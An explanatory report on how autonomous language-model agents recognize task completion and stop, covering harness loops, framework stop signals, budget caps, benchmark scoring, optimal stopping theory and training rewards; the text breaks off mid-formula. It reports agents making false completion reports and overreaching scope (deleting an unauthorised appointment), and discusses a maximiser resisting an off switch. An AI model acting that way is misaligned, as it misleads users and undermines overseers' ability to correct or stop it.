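# How autonomous agents can recognize completion and stop acting

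## What does it mean for an agent to be finished, and who decides?

An autonomous agent is a computer program that pursues a goal set by a person, choosing and carrying out a series of actions with little or no supervision. In most current agents, a large language model chooses the actions, which may be web searches, file edits, calendar changes or the movements of a robot arm. The agent has to do the task, recognize that the task is done, and then stop. These abilities are separate, so an agent can do the work well and still fail to recognize that it has finished, or it can stop with half the work undone.

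### The agent loop

The program around the model, called the harness, runs a loop. It sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model returns text, a request to use a tool (a tool call), or both. The harness executes the call, adds the result (the observation) to what the model reads next, and calls the model again. Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, gives an example in which a user asks for the failing tests in one file to be fixed. Over four turns of the loop, the agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the code, edits it and reruns the tests, and then reports that all three pass. The run ended because the fourth reply contained no tool call, not because the tests passed.

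Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by trial and error. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state of its environment. The *reward* is a number the environment returns after an action, and the goal of training is to find the policy that collects the most total reward. A *value function* gives the total reward the agent can expect from a given state onward if it follows its policy. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines *partial observability* as a condition in which the agent has access only to an incomplete description of the state. An *episode* is one self-contained stretch of interaction that ends when the agent reaches a *terminal state*. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* gives the examples of a play of a game and a trip through a maze.

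The rules of a board game determine when it ends. Checkmate ends a chess game even if the loser has not noticed it. A calendar or a code repository has no such rule, and an agent can keep changing it indefinitely, so something else has to end the episode.

### Completion, recognition and the stop action

In this report, a task is complete when the world meets the condition the task set, whether or not the agent has any sign of it. Recognition is the agent's judgement that the task is complete, and the stop action is the step by which the agent ends its own run. An observer can check for completion by inspecting the world and for the stop action by reading the log. Recognition leaves no direct trace, so researchers have to infer it from what the agent reports and does next.

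Robot navigation researchers faced this question some years before language-model agents existed. In some experiments, the simulator ended an episode and counted it as a success as soon as the robot came close enough to its goal. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) objected in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* that a robot could pass such a test by stumbling on the goal. They recommended giving every agent a DONE action and judging its position when it used that action. An agent that never issued DONE would fail, however close it had come to the goal.

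Partial observability makes it hard even for an agent that acts well to recognize that it has finished. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang et al., 2026) describes an agent with only a first-person camera view that has to turn on a lamp. It turns the lamp on, doesn't register that the task is complete, and keeps moving around the house. Similarly, in office software, a "sent" result from a message tool means only that a server accepted the message, not that anyone received it.

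### One task, five outcomes

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to move a meeting to Friday at 14:00 and then notify all the participants. Suppose the agent has a calendar tool and a messaging tool. The task is complete when the calendar shows the new time and every participant has the notice.

In a *correct stop*, the agent moves the meeting, reads the calendar's confirmation, sends the notices, reads the confirmation that they were sent, and replies that it has done both. The reply is true and ends the run, and the agent has changed nothing else.

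An *overrun* starts the same way, but the agent keeps acting after completion. It may open the calendar again to check the time, which wastes a little money. It may also send the notices a second time, leaving a dozen people wondering whether the meeting has moved again. Definitions differ somewhat on where an overrun begins. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines a "termination miss" as any activity after the agent's final answer. That definition suits question answering. When the task is to change a calendar or spreadsheet, it is better to count from the point when the change is complete, since an agent that overruns may never give a final answer.

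A *premature stop* ends the run before completion. For example, the agent might move the meeting and then write "Next: notify participants" without calling the messaging tool. Many harnesses would end the run there, even though the agent has just written down the missing step. An agent can also give up too early. *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), a study in which eight blind computer users worked with an agent for three weeks, describes a task that called for custom margins in Word. The agent could not find the setting and wrongly reported that Word had no such option.

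In a *false completion report*, the agent tells the user that the task is done when it isn't. For example, it writes that everyone knows about the new time, even though the messaging tool returned errors for two of the addresses. A false report usually accompanies a premature stop, but it does separate harm because it leaves the user with no reason to check for the missing notices and send them.

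The last outcome is *scope overreach*, in which the agent goes beyond the actions and changes that the user's request authorised (the task's scope). Suppose Friday at 14:00 is already taken, and the agent deletes the other appointment to make room. Both conditions of the task now hold, the agent stops on time, and its report may be entirely true, but nobody authorised the deletion. Overreach can also happen after completion, so it can overlap with an overrun. Sending a second round of notices is plausibly both, while checking the calendar again is only an overrun.

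### Who ends the run

A person reading the log could sort a run of the meeting task into one of these outcomes, but the harness typically reads just one signal to decide whether to call the model again. Wang and colleagues surveyed seventeen widely used agent frameworks, the software kits from which developers build harnesses, and recorded which signal each one reads. The model generates the signal in thirteen of them, and the framework's own code decides in three. The documentation for the remaining one, CrewAI, gave a cap on iterations but no rule for normal completion. Wang and colleagues chose the frameworks for coverage rather than at random, so these counts don't estimate proportions for agents in general. They do show that letting the model decide is ordinary practice in well-known software.

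| What ends the run | Frameworks that use it | What the signal establishes |
|---|---|---|
| A reply with no tool call | OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK, LangGraph's prebuilt agent, LangChain, Vercel AI SDK, Agno | The model wrote text and requested no action |
| A dedicated completion tool | smolagents, Google ADK, AutoGPT (classic) | The model chose to end the run |
| An agreed phrase in the text | CAMEL, AutoGen | The phrase appeared |
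| A runtime rule | LlamaIndex Workflows, Dify | A condition that a developer wrote came true |
| A budget limit | Semantic Kernel; several others as a second line | The run used up its allowance |

MetaGPT and Mastra, which complete the thirteen, also leave the decision to the model but do not document the exact signal.

The most common signal in the survey is a reply with no tool call, but developers can infer very little about the task from it. A model may send one because it has finished, or because it is asking a question, announcing its next step or declining the request. Anthropic's kit therefore returns a separate "stop reason", which lets a developer tell a refusal, or a reply cut off for length, from a normal ending. Other software does not separate these cases as clearly. Wang and colleagues read the source code of OpenHands, a framework for coding agents, and found that a text-only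 reply sets the run's status to "finished", which the code defines as having completed the task. An agent that stops halfway through the work and sends only text is therefore recorded as having completed it. OpenHands also has a "stuck" status, but a different part of the program assigns it.

A dedicated completion tool removes some of this ambiguity, because a model cannot call it just by failing to do something else. The call can also carry a structured report. In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), agents write code to control a simulated two-armed robot and end an attempt by calling "done" with a summary and a true-or-false claim of success. They are told to call it when the task is complete or when they cannot proceed, so the call alone does not show that the task is complete, and the claim of success can be wrong. Wang and colleagues reproduce a run from a telecom benchmark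 in which the customer's connection had to reach at least 200 megabits per second. It measured 27.5, but the model called its done function and the harness ended the run. Using an agreed phrase in the text to signal completion has the same weakness, and a plain text match also cannot distinguish a model declaring the phrase from one mentioning it.

A runtime rule moves the decision out of the model. If the rule looks up the calendar entry and compares the list of recipients with the list of participants, its result is real evidence of completion. But somebody has to write such a rule for each kind of task, and whatever they leave out goes unchecked, so the deleted appointment would pass. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) describes a mixed arrangement, a mode of its coding agent in which the user states a goal and a second model checks whether it has been met each time the main model tries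 to stop. If it hasn't, the main model is sent back to work. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) replaces the second model with a fixed program, so that the agent only proposes to stop. A check of this kind, outside the model, is a completion gate. The case for some outside check is fairly strong, because Wang and colleagues found that almost every model they tested reported its own progress reliably at some stages of a task and unreliably at others.

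### Budget limits

A budget limit is a hard cap on steps, time, tokens or money. It ends the run whether or not the task is done, so reaching it does not show whether the task is complete. Wang and colleagues class it as a backstop. By default, Semantic Kernel stops after 5 iterations, Home Assistant after 10, the Vercel kit after 20 and OpenHands after 500. The programs do not all count exactly the same thing, but the hundredfold spread reflects how long each designer was willing to let an agent run, and none of these defaults can depend on the task at hand.

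Developers treat a run that hits its cap as an error. OpenAI's *Running agents* groups turn limits with tool failures, and separates both from runs that pause for a person's approval and later resume. But a capped run can return an error whether or not the work is done. In Anthropic's test-fixing example, a cap of two turns would have stopped the agent before it edited anything. A cap of three would have let it repair the code and see every test pass, but the run would still have returned an error because the closing message counts as a fourth turn. In CodeActionBench, four attempts by Claude Opus 5 achieved the physical goal and then hit a limit before the model had made any claim about it. Nobody can tell from the record whether the model had recognised success in those runs.

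Caps are also less exact than they look. Anthropic's software compares spending with the limit only after a response arrives, because the price depends on the tokens used. The total can therefore exceed the cap by the cost of that response plus whatever any helper agents spend before they stop. A cap also works only if it covers the loop that repeats. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a piece of published code that keeps calling a model as long as the model's output contains another tool call, with no local limit on calls or time. Because the model's output controls when the loop exits, the paper rightly does not count that exit as a bound.

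### What a success score hides

Benchmarks usually report one number, the share of tasks an agent succeeded at. That number merges different outcomes, depending on how the test computes it.

If success requires both the right state of the world and a proper ending, an agent that never did the task and an agent that did it but kept acting both score zero. Chen and colleagues built their test, VIGIL, to distinguish the two. Each episode gets a score W, which is 1 if the world satisfies the task's condition when the episode ends, and a score B, which is 1 only if the agent has also ended the episode with a report that matches the world. Averaged over episodes, W − B is the share in which the agent achieved the required state but did not correctly report it at the end. Two models, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, had almost the same W, at 40.4% and 39.9%, but their B scores were 37.1% and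 17.4%. Judged by B alone, the second model would seem much worse at household tasks, though it completed about as many and more often failed to end with a correct report. Chen and colleagues point out that an agent that reports success every time will also have a small gap, so a small gap does not necessarily show good judgment about completion.

Other tests inspect only the final state, which makes them lenient. An overrun passes if it breaks nothing, and scope overreach passes unless the checker looks for side effects. These tests also count a failed attempt as a failure whether or not the agent was honest about it, though that honesty matters a lot to anyone who has to act on the agent's report. In CodeActionBench, Claude Opus 5 with the benchmark's standard harness failed 38 of 75 attempts. It correctly reported failure in 14 of these, claimed success in 13, and made no claim in 11.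 GPT-6 Astra, running in a different harness, failed 20 attempts, reported failure in 14 of them, and claimed success in 3. The headline success rates, 49.3% and 73.3%, don't show how often each agent reported its failures.

### Tasks with no natural end

All five outcomes assume a condition that the world can satisfy, but some tasks have no such condition. The clearest cases are what reinforcement learning calls *continuing tasks*, which have no terminal state. An unending sum of rewards may grow without limit, so researchers discount it. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the discounted sum that the agent maximises as *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …, where *r*₁ is the next reward and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

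An agent that checks a channel for bug reports every hour can finish its work on each report, but the monitoring itself has no natural endpoint. In Anthropic's guide, each task in such a routine exits when its goal is met, while the routine runs until the user turns it off. The user decides when to stop, so an agent that ended the monitoring itself because the channel had been quiet for a week would have stopped prematurely.

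It is harder to say when open-ended research or improvement is finished. Anthropic warns that a request such as "improve this codebase" can run long. There is nearly always something left to improve. Similarly, an agent searching the literature can observe that its last ten queries turned up nothing new, but it cannot observe that no further paper exists. Better perception would not help much, because the request includes no standard for what counts as enough. The agent, or whoever configures it, has to decide whether the next step is likely to be worth the resources it would use.

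## When would an ideal agent stop?

Optimal stopping is the mathematical study of when to stop and when to take another step. *Optimal Stopping and Applications* (Ferguson, 2007) traces the subject to Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s on statistical tests that end as soon as the evidence is strong enough. At each step, the decision-maker can stop and collect a reward, or accept a penalty to make another observation. The theory assumes the decision-maker knows how likely each observation is and what each outcome is worth. Real agents rarely know either, but the ideal case shows what a good stopping decision depends on.

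### The value of one more step

Let *Y*ₙ be the payoff from stopping after *n* steps, minus the cost of those steps. Let *V*ₙ be the payoff the agent can expect from that point if it makes the best choice now and at every later step. Then

*V*ₙ = max{*Y*ₙ, E[*V*ₙ₊₁]}

where E stands for the expected value given everything the agent has observed so far. This is the Bellman equation for stopping. The agent should stop when *Y*ₙ is at least as large as E[*V*ₙ₊₁], which already includes the cost of going on. If the run has a last permitted step, the agent must stop there, so the value at that step is simply the payoff, and the equation then gives the earlier values one by one, working backward. The calculation soon becomes impractical. With ten possible observations at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ histories to evaluate.

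The *one-step look-ahead rule* takes much less computation. It compares stopping now with taking exactly one more step and then stopping, and the agent stops at the first point where *Y*ₙ ≥ E[*Y*ₙ₊₁]. As Ferguson explains in a later chapter, *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, this rule can make the agent stop too early but never too late. If one more step raises the expected payoff, going on is right, because the agent can always stop after that step. But if one more step doesn't raise it, two or three together still might. Suppose the payoffs for stopping now, after one step and after two steps are 1, 0 and 2. The agent stops at once and takes the 1, even though two steps would bring it 2. A programmer who reorganises working code faces similar payoffs, since the program may be broken halfway through and better at the end.

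The rule is optimal in what the theory calls the *monotone case*, where once the look-ahead comparison favours stopping, it will favour stopping at every later step, whatever the agent observes. The proof works backward. At the second-to-last step, the only alternative to stopping is one more step, which isn't worth taking, so stopping is best. At the step before that, the agent would stop next time anyway, so the only alternative is again a single step. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, back to the present. *Monotone Multiple Stopping and Last-Success Problems* (2026) calls this result a cornerstone of the theory. The result also holds for runs with no last step, under technical conditions on the payoffs.

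### How many checks are enough?

Suppose an agent is 90% sure that it has completed a job. In the other 10% of cases, one fault remains, and each check has a 50% chance of finding and fixing it. The payoff is 1 if the job is complete when the agent stops and 0 if it isn't.

The first check raises the chance of success by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If it finds the fault, the agent fixes the fault, knows the job is complete and stops. If it finds nothing, the agent should be more confident, but not certain. Before the check, there was a 0.90 chance that the job was sound and a 0.05 chance that it had a fault the check would miss, so the chance that a fault remains is now 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. A second check would raise the chance of success by half of that, or about 0.026, and the same calculation applies to each later check.

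| Clean checks so far | Chance that a fault remains | Gain from one more check | Gain minus a step cost of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.050 | +0.030 |
| 1 | 0.053 | 0.026 | +0.006 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.0135 | −0.0065 |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.007 | −0.013 |

If each check costs 0.02, the agent should check twice and stop. Every clean check lowers the chance of a remaining fault, which makes the problem monotone, so no other stopping rule can do better. Two checks raise the chance of success from 90% to 97.5% at an average cost of 0.039, for a net payoff of 0.936. Stopping at once gives 0.900, and checking three times gives 0.930.

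If checks take no time or resources, the gain from each further check shrinks but never reaches zero. The agent therefore keeps checking until it finds a fault, and in the nine cases out of ten where there is no fault, it never stops. If a job that is never handed over is worth nothing, the agent then gets nothing, even though each check looked worthwhile. Ferguson mentions similar problems in which the look-ahead rule is the worst possible rule, because the decision-maker continues forever and receives nothing.

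Raising the stakes adds surprisingly few checks as long as each check reduces the payoff. If success were worth a million times as much and each check still reduced the payoff by 0.02, the agent would stop after 22 clean checks, since each one roughly halves the remaining doubt. This assumes that each check has an independent chance of finding the fault, but an agent that reruns the same test will usually miss the same faults. If the test always catches half of the possible faults and never catches the others, the first check is still worth 0.05, but a second check after a clean result is worth nothing. The agent should then stop or find a different way to check.

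Proofreading is a closely related problem, and Ferguson notes that it also describes the decision of when to stop testing software. A manuscript contains an unknown number of misprints, and each reading has a cost, as does each misprint left in. Under the look-ahead rule, the proofreader stops when the next reading would cost at least as much as leaving in the misprints it should catch. Suppose the number of misprints follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of rare, independent events) with an average of ten, each reading catches half of those left, and a reading costs as much as one uncaught misprint. Successive readings should catch 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625 misprints, so the proofreader should stop after three. In this model, the proofreader can set the number of readings in advance, because the number of misprints found so far gives no information about how many remain.

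### When checking can do damage

A check may also harm finished work. For example, an agent that reopens a spreadsheet might overwrite a cell, or a test might write to the real database. Suppose each check has a 1% chance of ruining the job in a way that no later check can detect or repair. Even if checks carry no other penalty, the agent should now stop after three clean ones, with about a 96% chance of success overall. A fourth would be more likely to ruin sound work than to rescue faulty work. If each check also carries a penalty of 0.02, the agent should check only once.

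Ferguson analyses a starker version, the *burglar problem*. A burglar succeeds at each burglary with probability β and gains an average of μ, but loses everything if caught. The best rule is to retire once the accumulated gains reach βμ/(1 − β). With a 90% chance of success and an average haul of $1,000, that threshold is $9,000. The chance of being caught stays the same, but the burglar has more to lose as the gains grow. Similarly, an agent that has done ten hours of good work in a shared folder should require a larger expected benefit from a risky extra step than an agent that has just started.

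### Judging whether the work is done

In the checking example, the agent starts with a probability that the work is complete. An agent in the middle of a task also has to notice when the work becomes complete. A problem that Albert Shiryaev studied in 1963 models this well. An observer watches a stream of readings whose pattern will change at some unknown time, and wants to sound an alarm as soon as possible after the change. A false alarm carries a fixed penalty, and each step of delay after the change adds a penalty of 1. Ferguson lists uses in monitoring heart patients and production lines. If the change is the completion of a task, a false alarm means stopping too early and a delay means continuing after the work is done.

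The look-ahead rule compares stopping now with taking one more step. The extra step is wasted if the task is already complete, but it avoids a premature stop if the task becomes complete on that step. Suppose a premature stop is as bad as 20 wasted steps, and each step has a 10% chance of completing an unfinished task. The agent should then continue at least until it is two-thirds sure that the task is complete. This is a minimum because the problem isn't monotone, so the look-ahead rule may stop too soon. If the next few observations are likely to show whether the task is complete, the agent may do better to wait for more certainty.

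All of this depends on the agent's probabilities being right. In the checking example, an agent that is 99% sure when it should be 90% sure won't check at all, so its net payoff is 0.900 instead of 0.936. An agent that is only 50% sure will require five clean checks before it stops, for a net payoff of 0.903. Overconfidence and underconfidence reduce the payoff by almost the same amount here, though the user gets unchecked work in the first case and a slow agent in the second.

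*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) applies optimal stopping to a small language model that can hand a problem to a larger one partway through its answer. The small model should hand over when its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, which depends on how reliable the larger model is and on the penalties for a handover, a wrong answer and each remaining step. For instance, if the larger model is right 90% of the time, and the penalties are 1 for a wrong answer, 0.2 for a handover and 0.01 for each of ten remaining steps, then handing over beats finishing alone whenever the small model's chance of success is below 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8. An ideal model would hand over slightly less readily, because it could also wait a step or two to learn more. Shaikh proves that the extra loss from using an imperfect estimate is limited by how badly calibrated the estimate is, and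 concludes that better calibration matters more than a smarter router between models. A trial with two Qwen coding models confirmed two of three predictions made in advance, but it used one constant threshold, so it did not test the full stopping rule.

### How long to think before acting

An agent can also spend too long deliberating. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, studied programs that choose among several actions and can first run simulations to estimate how good each one is, as a Go program does before a move. Each simulation costs *c*. The program should simulate until further simulations are no longer worth their cost, and Hay and colleagues proved a limit on how many it will run on average:

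E[*N*] ≤ (E[max *U*] − max *μ*) / *c*

*N* is the number of simulations under the best policy, *U* is the true values of the actions, and *μ* is the program's current estimates of them. The difference in brackets is the *value of perfect information*, which is how much better the program would expect to do if it knew every action's true value before choosing.

The best policy does at least as well as acting immediately, so the improvement it gets from simulating must at least equal the average penalty for simulating, *c* × E[*N*]. That improvement cannot exceed what perfect information would provide, which gives the bound. In the checking example, certainty of success would be worth another 0.1 and each check carries a penalty of 0.02, so by the same argument the agent should make at most five checks on average. The best rule makes an average of 1.95.

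The bound applies only to the average, and a single run can go on much longer. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between an action that succeeds half the time and one whose success rate is equally likely to be one-third or two-thirds. If simulations use few enough resources, the program should continue while the second action's successes and failures are tied or differ by one. After a tie, the next two simulations produce another tie with probability 4/9 (the paper prints 1/3, but this doesn't affect the argument). About three runs in 10,000 will still be tied after twenty simulations. No fixed number of steps guarantees that a run will end, although the chance of it running forever is zero.

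In some cases, there is a firm maximum on the number of simulations worth running. Suppose the program is choosing between an action with a known value and one whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each simulation reduces its net utility by c. Hay and colleagues show that the best policy never runs more than 1/(4*c*) − 3 simulations. If c is 0.01, the maximum is 22, so a limit of 22 would never cut off a worthwhile simulation. They also found that the look-ahead rule often stops far too early in these problems, because it can take several simulations to change which action looks best.

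### Searching for a good enough result

Many tasks have no single finished state, only better and worse results. For example, a model can write another draft of an advertisement and keep whichever is best. The economist Martin Weitzman solved this kind of problem in the late 1970s, using closed boxes as the example. Each box contains a reward of unknown size and costs something to open. The decision-maker can stop at any time and take the best reward found so far.

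If all the boxes are alike and there is no limit on their number, the best rule is to keep opening them until one contains at least τ, where τ solves

E[(*X* − τ)⁺] = *c*

*X* is the reward in the next box, *c* is the cost of opening it, and the plus sign means that negative differences count as zero. The left side is the average improvement from opening one more box when the best reward so far is τ, so at τ this improvement equals the cost. Suppose rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and opening a box costs 0.02. The average improvement is then (1 − τ)²/2, which equals 0.02 when τ = 0.8. The decision-maker opens five boxes on average and ends with an average reward of 0.9, or 0.8 after costs. Opening a fixed number of boxes gives at most about 0.74 on average after costs, with six boxes.

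Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, applied this rule to language models. In best-of-*N*, a common method, a model generates a fixed number of answers, a second model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Their method instead treats each answer as a box. The distribution of scores is unknown in advance, so the method estimates τ from the answers generated so far and stops once the best score exceeds the estimate. It deliberately sets the early estimates high. Because scores vary greatly between prompts, it also rescales them against an estimate of the top 1% for each prompt. On two standard datasets, it matched the scores of best-of-*N* with 15–35% fewer answers on average.

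This is useful evidence that a stopping rule can save work without losing quality, as long as quality is measured by the score. If the scoring model gives a wrong answer a high score, the system will stop early and return it. The method also relies on earlier answers remaining available, which is true of drafts but not of an agent's changes to a live calendar.

The best-known result in optimal stopping, the 37% rule, fits task completion poorly. It solves the *secretary problem*, in which an employer interviews a known number of applicants in random order and must accept or reject each one on the spot. *Knowing When To Stop* (Hill, 2009) describes the same problem with 100 face-down cards. The player has the best chance of picking the highest card, about 37%, by turning over 37 cards without stopping and then stopping at the next card that is higher than all the previous ones.

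The rule depends on conditions that agents seldom face. The employer can't go back to an earlier applicant, interviews take no time or money, and the second-best applicant is worth no more than the worst. An agent can usually keep an earlier draft, each step takes time or money, and a good result is useful even if a better one exists. Most importantly, the employer can only compare applicants with one another, whereas an agent can often compare its result with what the user asked for. If the tests pass on the third of 100 permitted steps, the agent has no reason to reject that result just because it has taken fewer than 37 steps.

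### Why a limited goal may not limit action

Nick Bostrom and Nate Soares have both argued that an agent that chooses whatever action gives the highest expected score may do a lot of work even if its goal is small.

In Bostrom's version, from his book *Superintelligence* (summarised by an online reading group in *Superintelligence 12*), an AI's only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it can still become slightly more certain that there are ten, because it may have miscounted or its memory may be wrong. Since it values nothing else, becoming more certain is always better than stopping, and a sufficiently powerful AI might turn enormous resources into equipment for checking.

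Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, argues that maximising an *expected* score can turn a bounded goal into an open-ended one. The example is the scene in the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broom's score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise, so extra water doesn't raise the score once the cauldron is full. Even if the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, another pail may raise that probability slightly, in case there is a leak or "full" means a little above the brim, so the broom keeps fetching water.

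The argument is sound if its assumptions hold, and they are the same as in the checking example with no step cost. The agent must choose the highest-scoring action, it must always have some way to raise its probability of success, and nothing else may lower its score. People rarely behave like this because they have other things to do with their time, which acts as a step cost. A step cost of 0.001 per pail would be enough to stop the broom at 99.9%, because another pail could raise the probability of success by at most 0.001.

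However, a penalty for each step only helps with harms that are roughly proportional to the number of steps. An agent might find a single step with enormous consequences, such as starting a program that fetches water indefinitely. Similarly, an agent that must deliver milk within ten minutes gains nothing by checking after the deadline, but it may still go to extremes before then. If told to deliver the milk "as soon as possible", the agent may deliver it promptly and then devote unlimited effort to confirming that it did.

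An off switch is not a complete answer either. As Soares points out, a capable maximiser has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off if being switched off would lower its expected score. One proposal is to adjust the scoring so that the agent expects the same score whether or not someone uses the switch. Soares says this amounts to making the agent act as if nobody will ever use it. The agent then won't interfere with the switch, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working.

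It is less clear how far this applies to current agents. Soares describes a program that searches for an action with a high expected score, and a language-model agent doesn't necessarily do that. Its behavior depends on its training, including whether the rewards discouraged unnecessary steps.

### Satisficing, quantilizing and penalties for side effects

*Satisficing* means accepting any option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. In the checking example, an agent that stops once its chance of success reaches 95% would check twice, as it does with a step cost of 0.02. The advantage is that nobody has to set a step cost.

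A satisficer is allowed to stop at that point but doesn't have to. A huge and destructive plan also passes the 95% threshold, and the rule gives no reason to prefer the modest one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares make a related objection in *Can we just make it lazy?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a smarter-than-human AI that only wanted to get the job done might find it just as easy to build a harder-working AI to do it, and conclude that satisficing AIs "aren't a stable equilibrium". Another page, *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, adds that pushing toward a goal without limit is a simpler and more stable structure for planning than pushing a little and then stopping.

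The first objection identifies a real gap, but it holds only if building another AI is as easy as stopping. Once an agent has reached its threshold, stopping is normally the easiest option. If the agent breaks ties in favour of less effort, it has a reason to stop, though this brings back a step cost. The claim about simpler structures is harder to assess, because Yudkowsky and Soares offer it as a lesson from past research and admit that their analogies simplify the underlying reason.

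*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* is more optimistic. It compares such preferences to human hunger, which evolution made strong but which is easily satisfied and compatible with being a good person. In this view, the danger comes from developers leaving the AI no better way to get what it wants than evading their control. The comparison works only if the preference switches off once satisfied. Bostrom's paperclip maker, unlike a person who has eaten, keeps gathering evidence that it has met its goal. Yudkowsky and Soares also object, in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, that an AI that could get everything it wants without harming people might still not bother to avoid harming them.

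*Quantilizing* limits how hard the agent optimises. The agent starts from a *base distribution*, which gives the probability of each action in a range, such as the actions a competent person might take in the same situation. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to their original probabilities. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formal definition along these lines. If *q* is 1%, no action can be more than 100 times as likely as in the base distribution. The agent therefore has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking a disastrous action that a person would take one time in a million. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten one.

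The protection weakens over a long run. With 100 separate choices, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, the total risk is about 1%. Quantilizing also doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop on time. Suppose that 99% of people would leave a full cauldron alone and 1% would add another pail to be safe. If the extra pail has the highest expected score, an agent that picks from the top 1% will always add it, and one that picks from the top 10% will add it one time in ten.

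*Embedded Agency* raises further problems with quantilizing. It's unclear where a trustworthy base distribution would come from or how to choose an acceptable level of risk. Tightening the selection may seem to improve performance until the system suddenly fails. A quantilizing agent also has no particular reason to make the agents it builds quantilize too, and Yudkowsky and Soares have much the same worry about satisficing. Most of the safety comes from the base distribution. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizing among the decision rules it argues tend to seek power, but it analyses quantilizing from a uniform distribution, in which every available option starts out equally likely, and that is a poor model of careful human behaviour.

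A penalty for side effects accounts for harm that a per-step penalty misses. The more the agent changes the world beyond the change the user wanted, the more points it loses. Soares lists such *impact measures* as an open research problem, alongside formal ways of telling an agent not to try too hard. The idea is attractive for stopping because, once the task is complete, almost any further action changes something and gains very little, so doing nothing scores best.

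Choosing a baseline to compare the world with is difficult. If the baseline is the world before the task began, the agent may try to undo changes that other people made in the meantime. If it is what would have happened had the agent done nothing, the agent may try to cancel the useful consequences of its own success. A penalty that is too small still allows harm, and one that is too large may prevent the agent from doing the task. Someone also has to specify which changes count. In the example of the rescheduled meeting, the penalty must allow the agent to move the meeting but not to delete the other appointment.

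## Why does a reward paid only at the end fail to teach stopping?

Developers often train language-model agents with a terminal reward, given once at the end of an episode for the final result. In the formal version in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the model writes its actions as tokens (words or fragments of words), and the last token of the run receives the reward while every earlier token receives zero. A coding agent, for example, might get 1 if its final code passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't. This gives the agent a reason to complete the task but not to stop at any particular moment afterward, as long as the final code still passes.

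### No practice after the goal

Many training environments end the episode themselves when the agent reaches the goal. *Gymnasium* (2024) describes a standard software interface for reinforcement learning in which an agent that reaches a terminal state cannot take another step until the environment resets. *Jaxnasium* (2026) describes a newer toolkit that starts the next episode automatically. It saves the old episode's last observation for the training algorithm, but the agent never chooses an action in response to it.

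Suppose a simulator resets as soon as a robot puts a cup on the table. A real kitchen doesn't reset, so the robot has to choose an action with the cup already on the table, which it never had to do in training. Its policy will still produce an action, because a policy produces one for any input. In every similar situation the robot has practised, the cup was not yet on the table and the right choice was to do something, so it may well pick the cup up again. This is only a prediction about how the robot generalises. Language models may generalise better here, because they have also learned from a lot of text in which people finish a job and say so.

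### Training robots to use a "done" action

The DONE action that Anderson and colleagues recommended for navigation removes this gap, because the episode continues until the agent ends it or runs out of time. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) extended the recommendation to tasks in which a robot has to find an object, such as a monitor. Anderson and colleagues also proposed a score for successful runs that divides the shortest possible path by the path the agent took, so an agent that travels twice as far as necessary receives half the maximum score. Wandering after reaching the goal lowers this score, although turning on the spot does not. The score is meant for evaluation, so an agent can learn from it only if developers also build it into the reward.

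The new action proved hard to learn. *Structured Exploration Through Instruction Enhancement for Object Navigation* (2022) reports that misusing it was one of the main ways agents failed, and that agents trained considerably faster when the action did not end the episode. A likely reason is that an untrained agent picks its actions almost at random. If one of seven actions ends the episode, the agent has only about a 5% chance of lasting 20 steps, so it rarely gets far enough to find anything and first has to learn not to stop. The 2022 paper's solution was to let the agent query a separate module that judged whether it had satisfied the instruction. Querying too early did no harm because it did not end the episode.

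Step penalties are another common addition. In *HiRO-Nav* (2026), a robot gets 10 points if it issues "end" close to the target with the target in view, and it loses 0.01 points for every step. It loses 0.2 points if it takes twenty needless steps after arrival, but misses out on all 10 if it ends in the wrong place. Under this scoring, the robot should take up to ten more steps for each percentage point they add to its chance of success.

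The same scheme rewards the robot for moving closer to the target and deducts nothing for moving away. As the paper describes it, a robot that steps back 0.2 metres and then forward again would gain 0.2 points and lose 0.02. Developers who add a reward to help an agent find its goal can therefore be rewarding it for continuing to move.

### Eight runs that reach the goal

When reward comes only at the end and steps carry no penalty, an agent that stops before completion gets nothing, while one that stops late usually still gets the full reward. An ideal agent would therefore keep going, like the broom in the previous section. But training samples runs and adjusts the model according to how they turned out, rather than calculating an ideal policy.

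A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and each run gets an *advantage*, which measures how it did compared with the rest of the group:

*A* = (*R* − *R̄*) / σ

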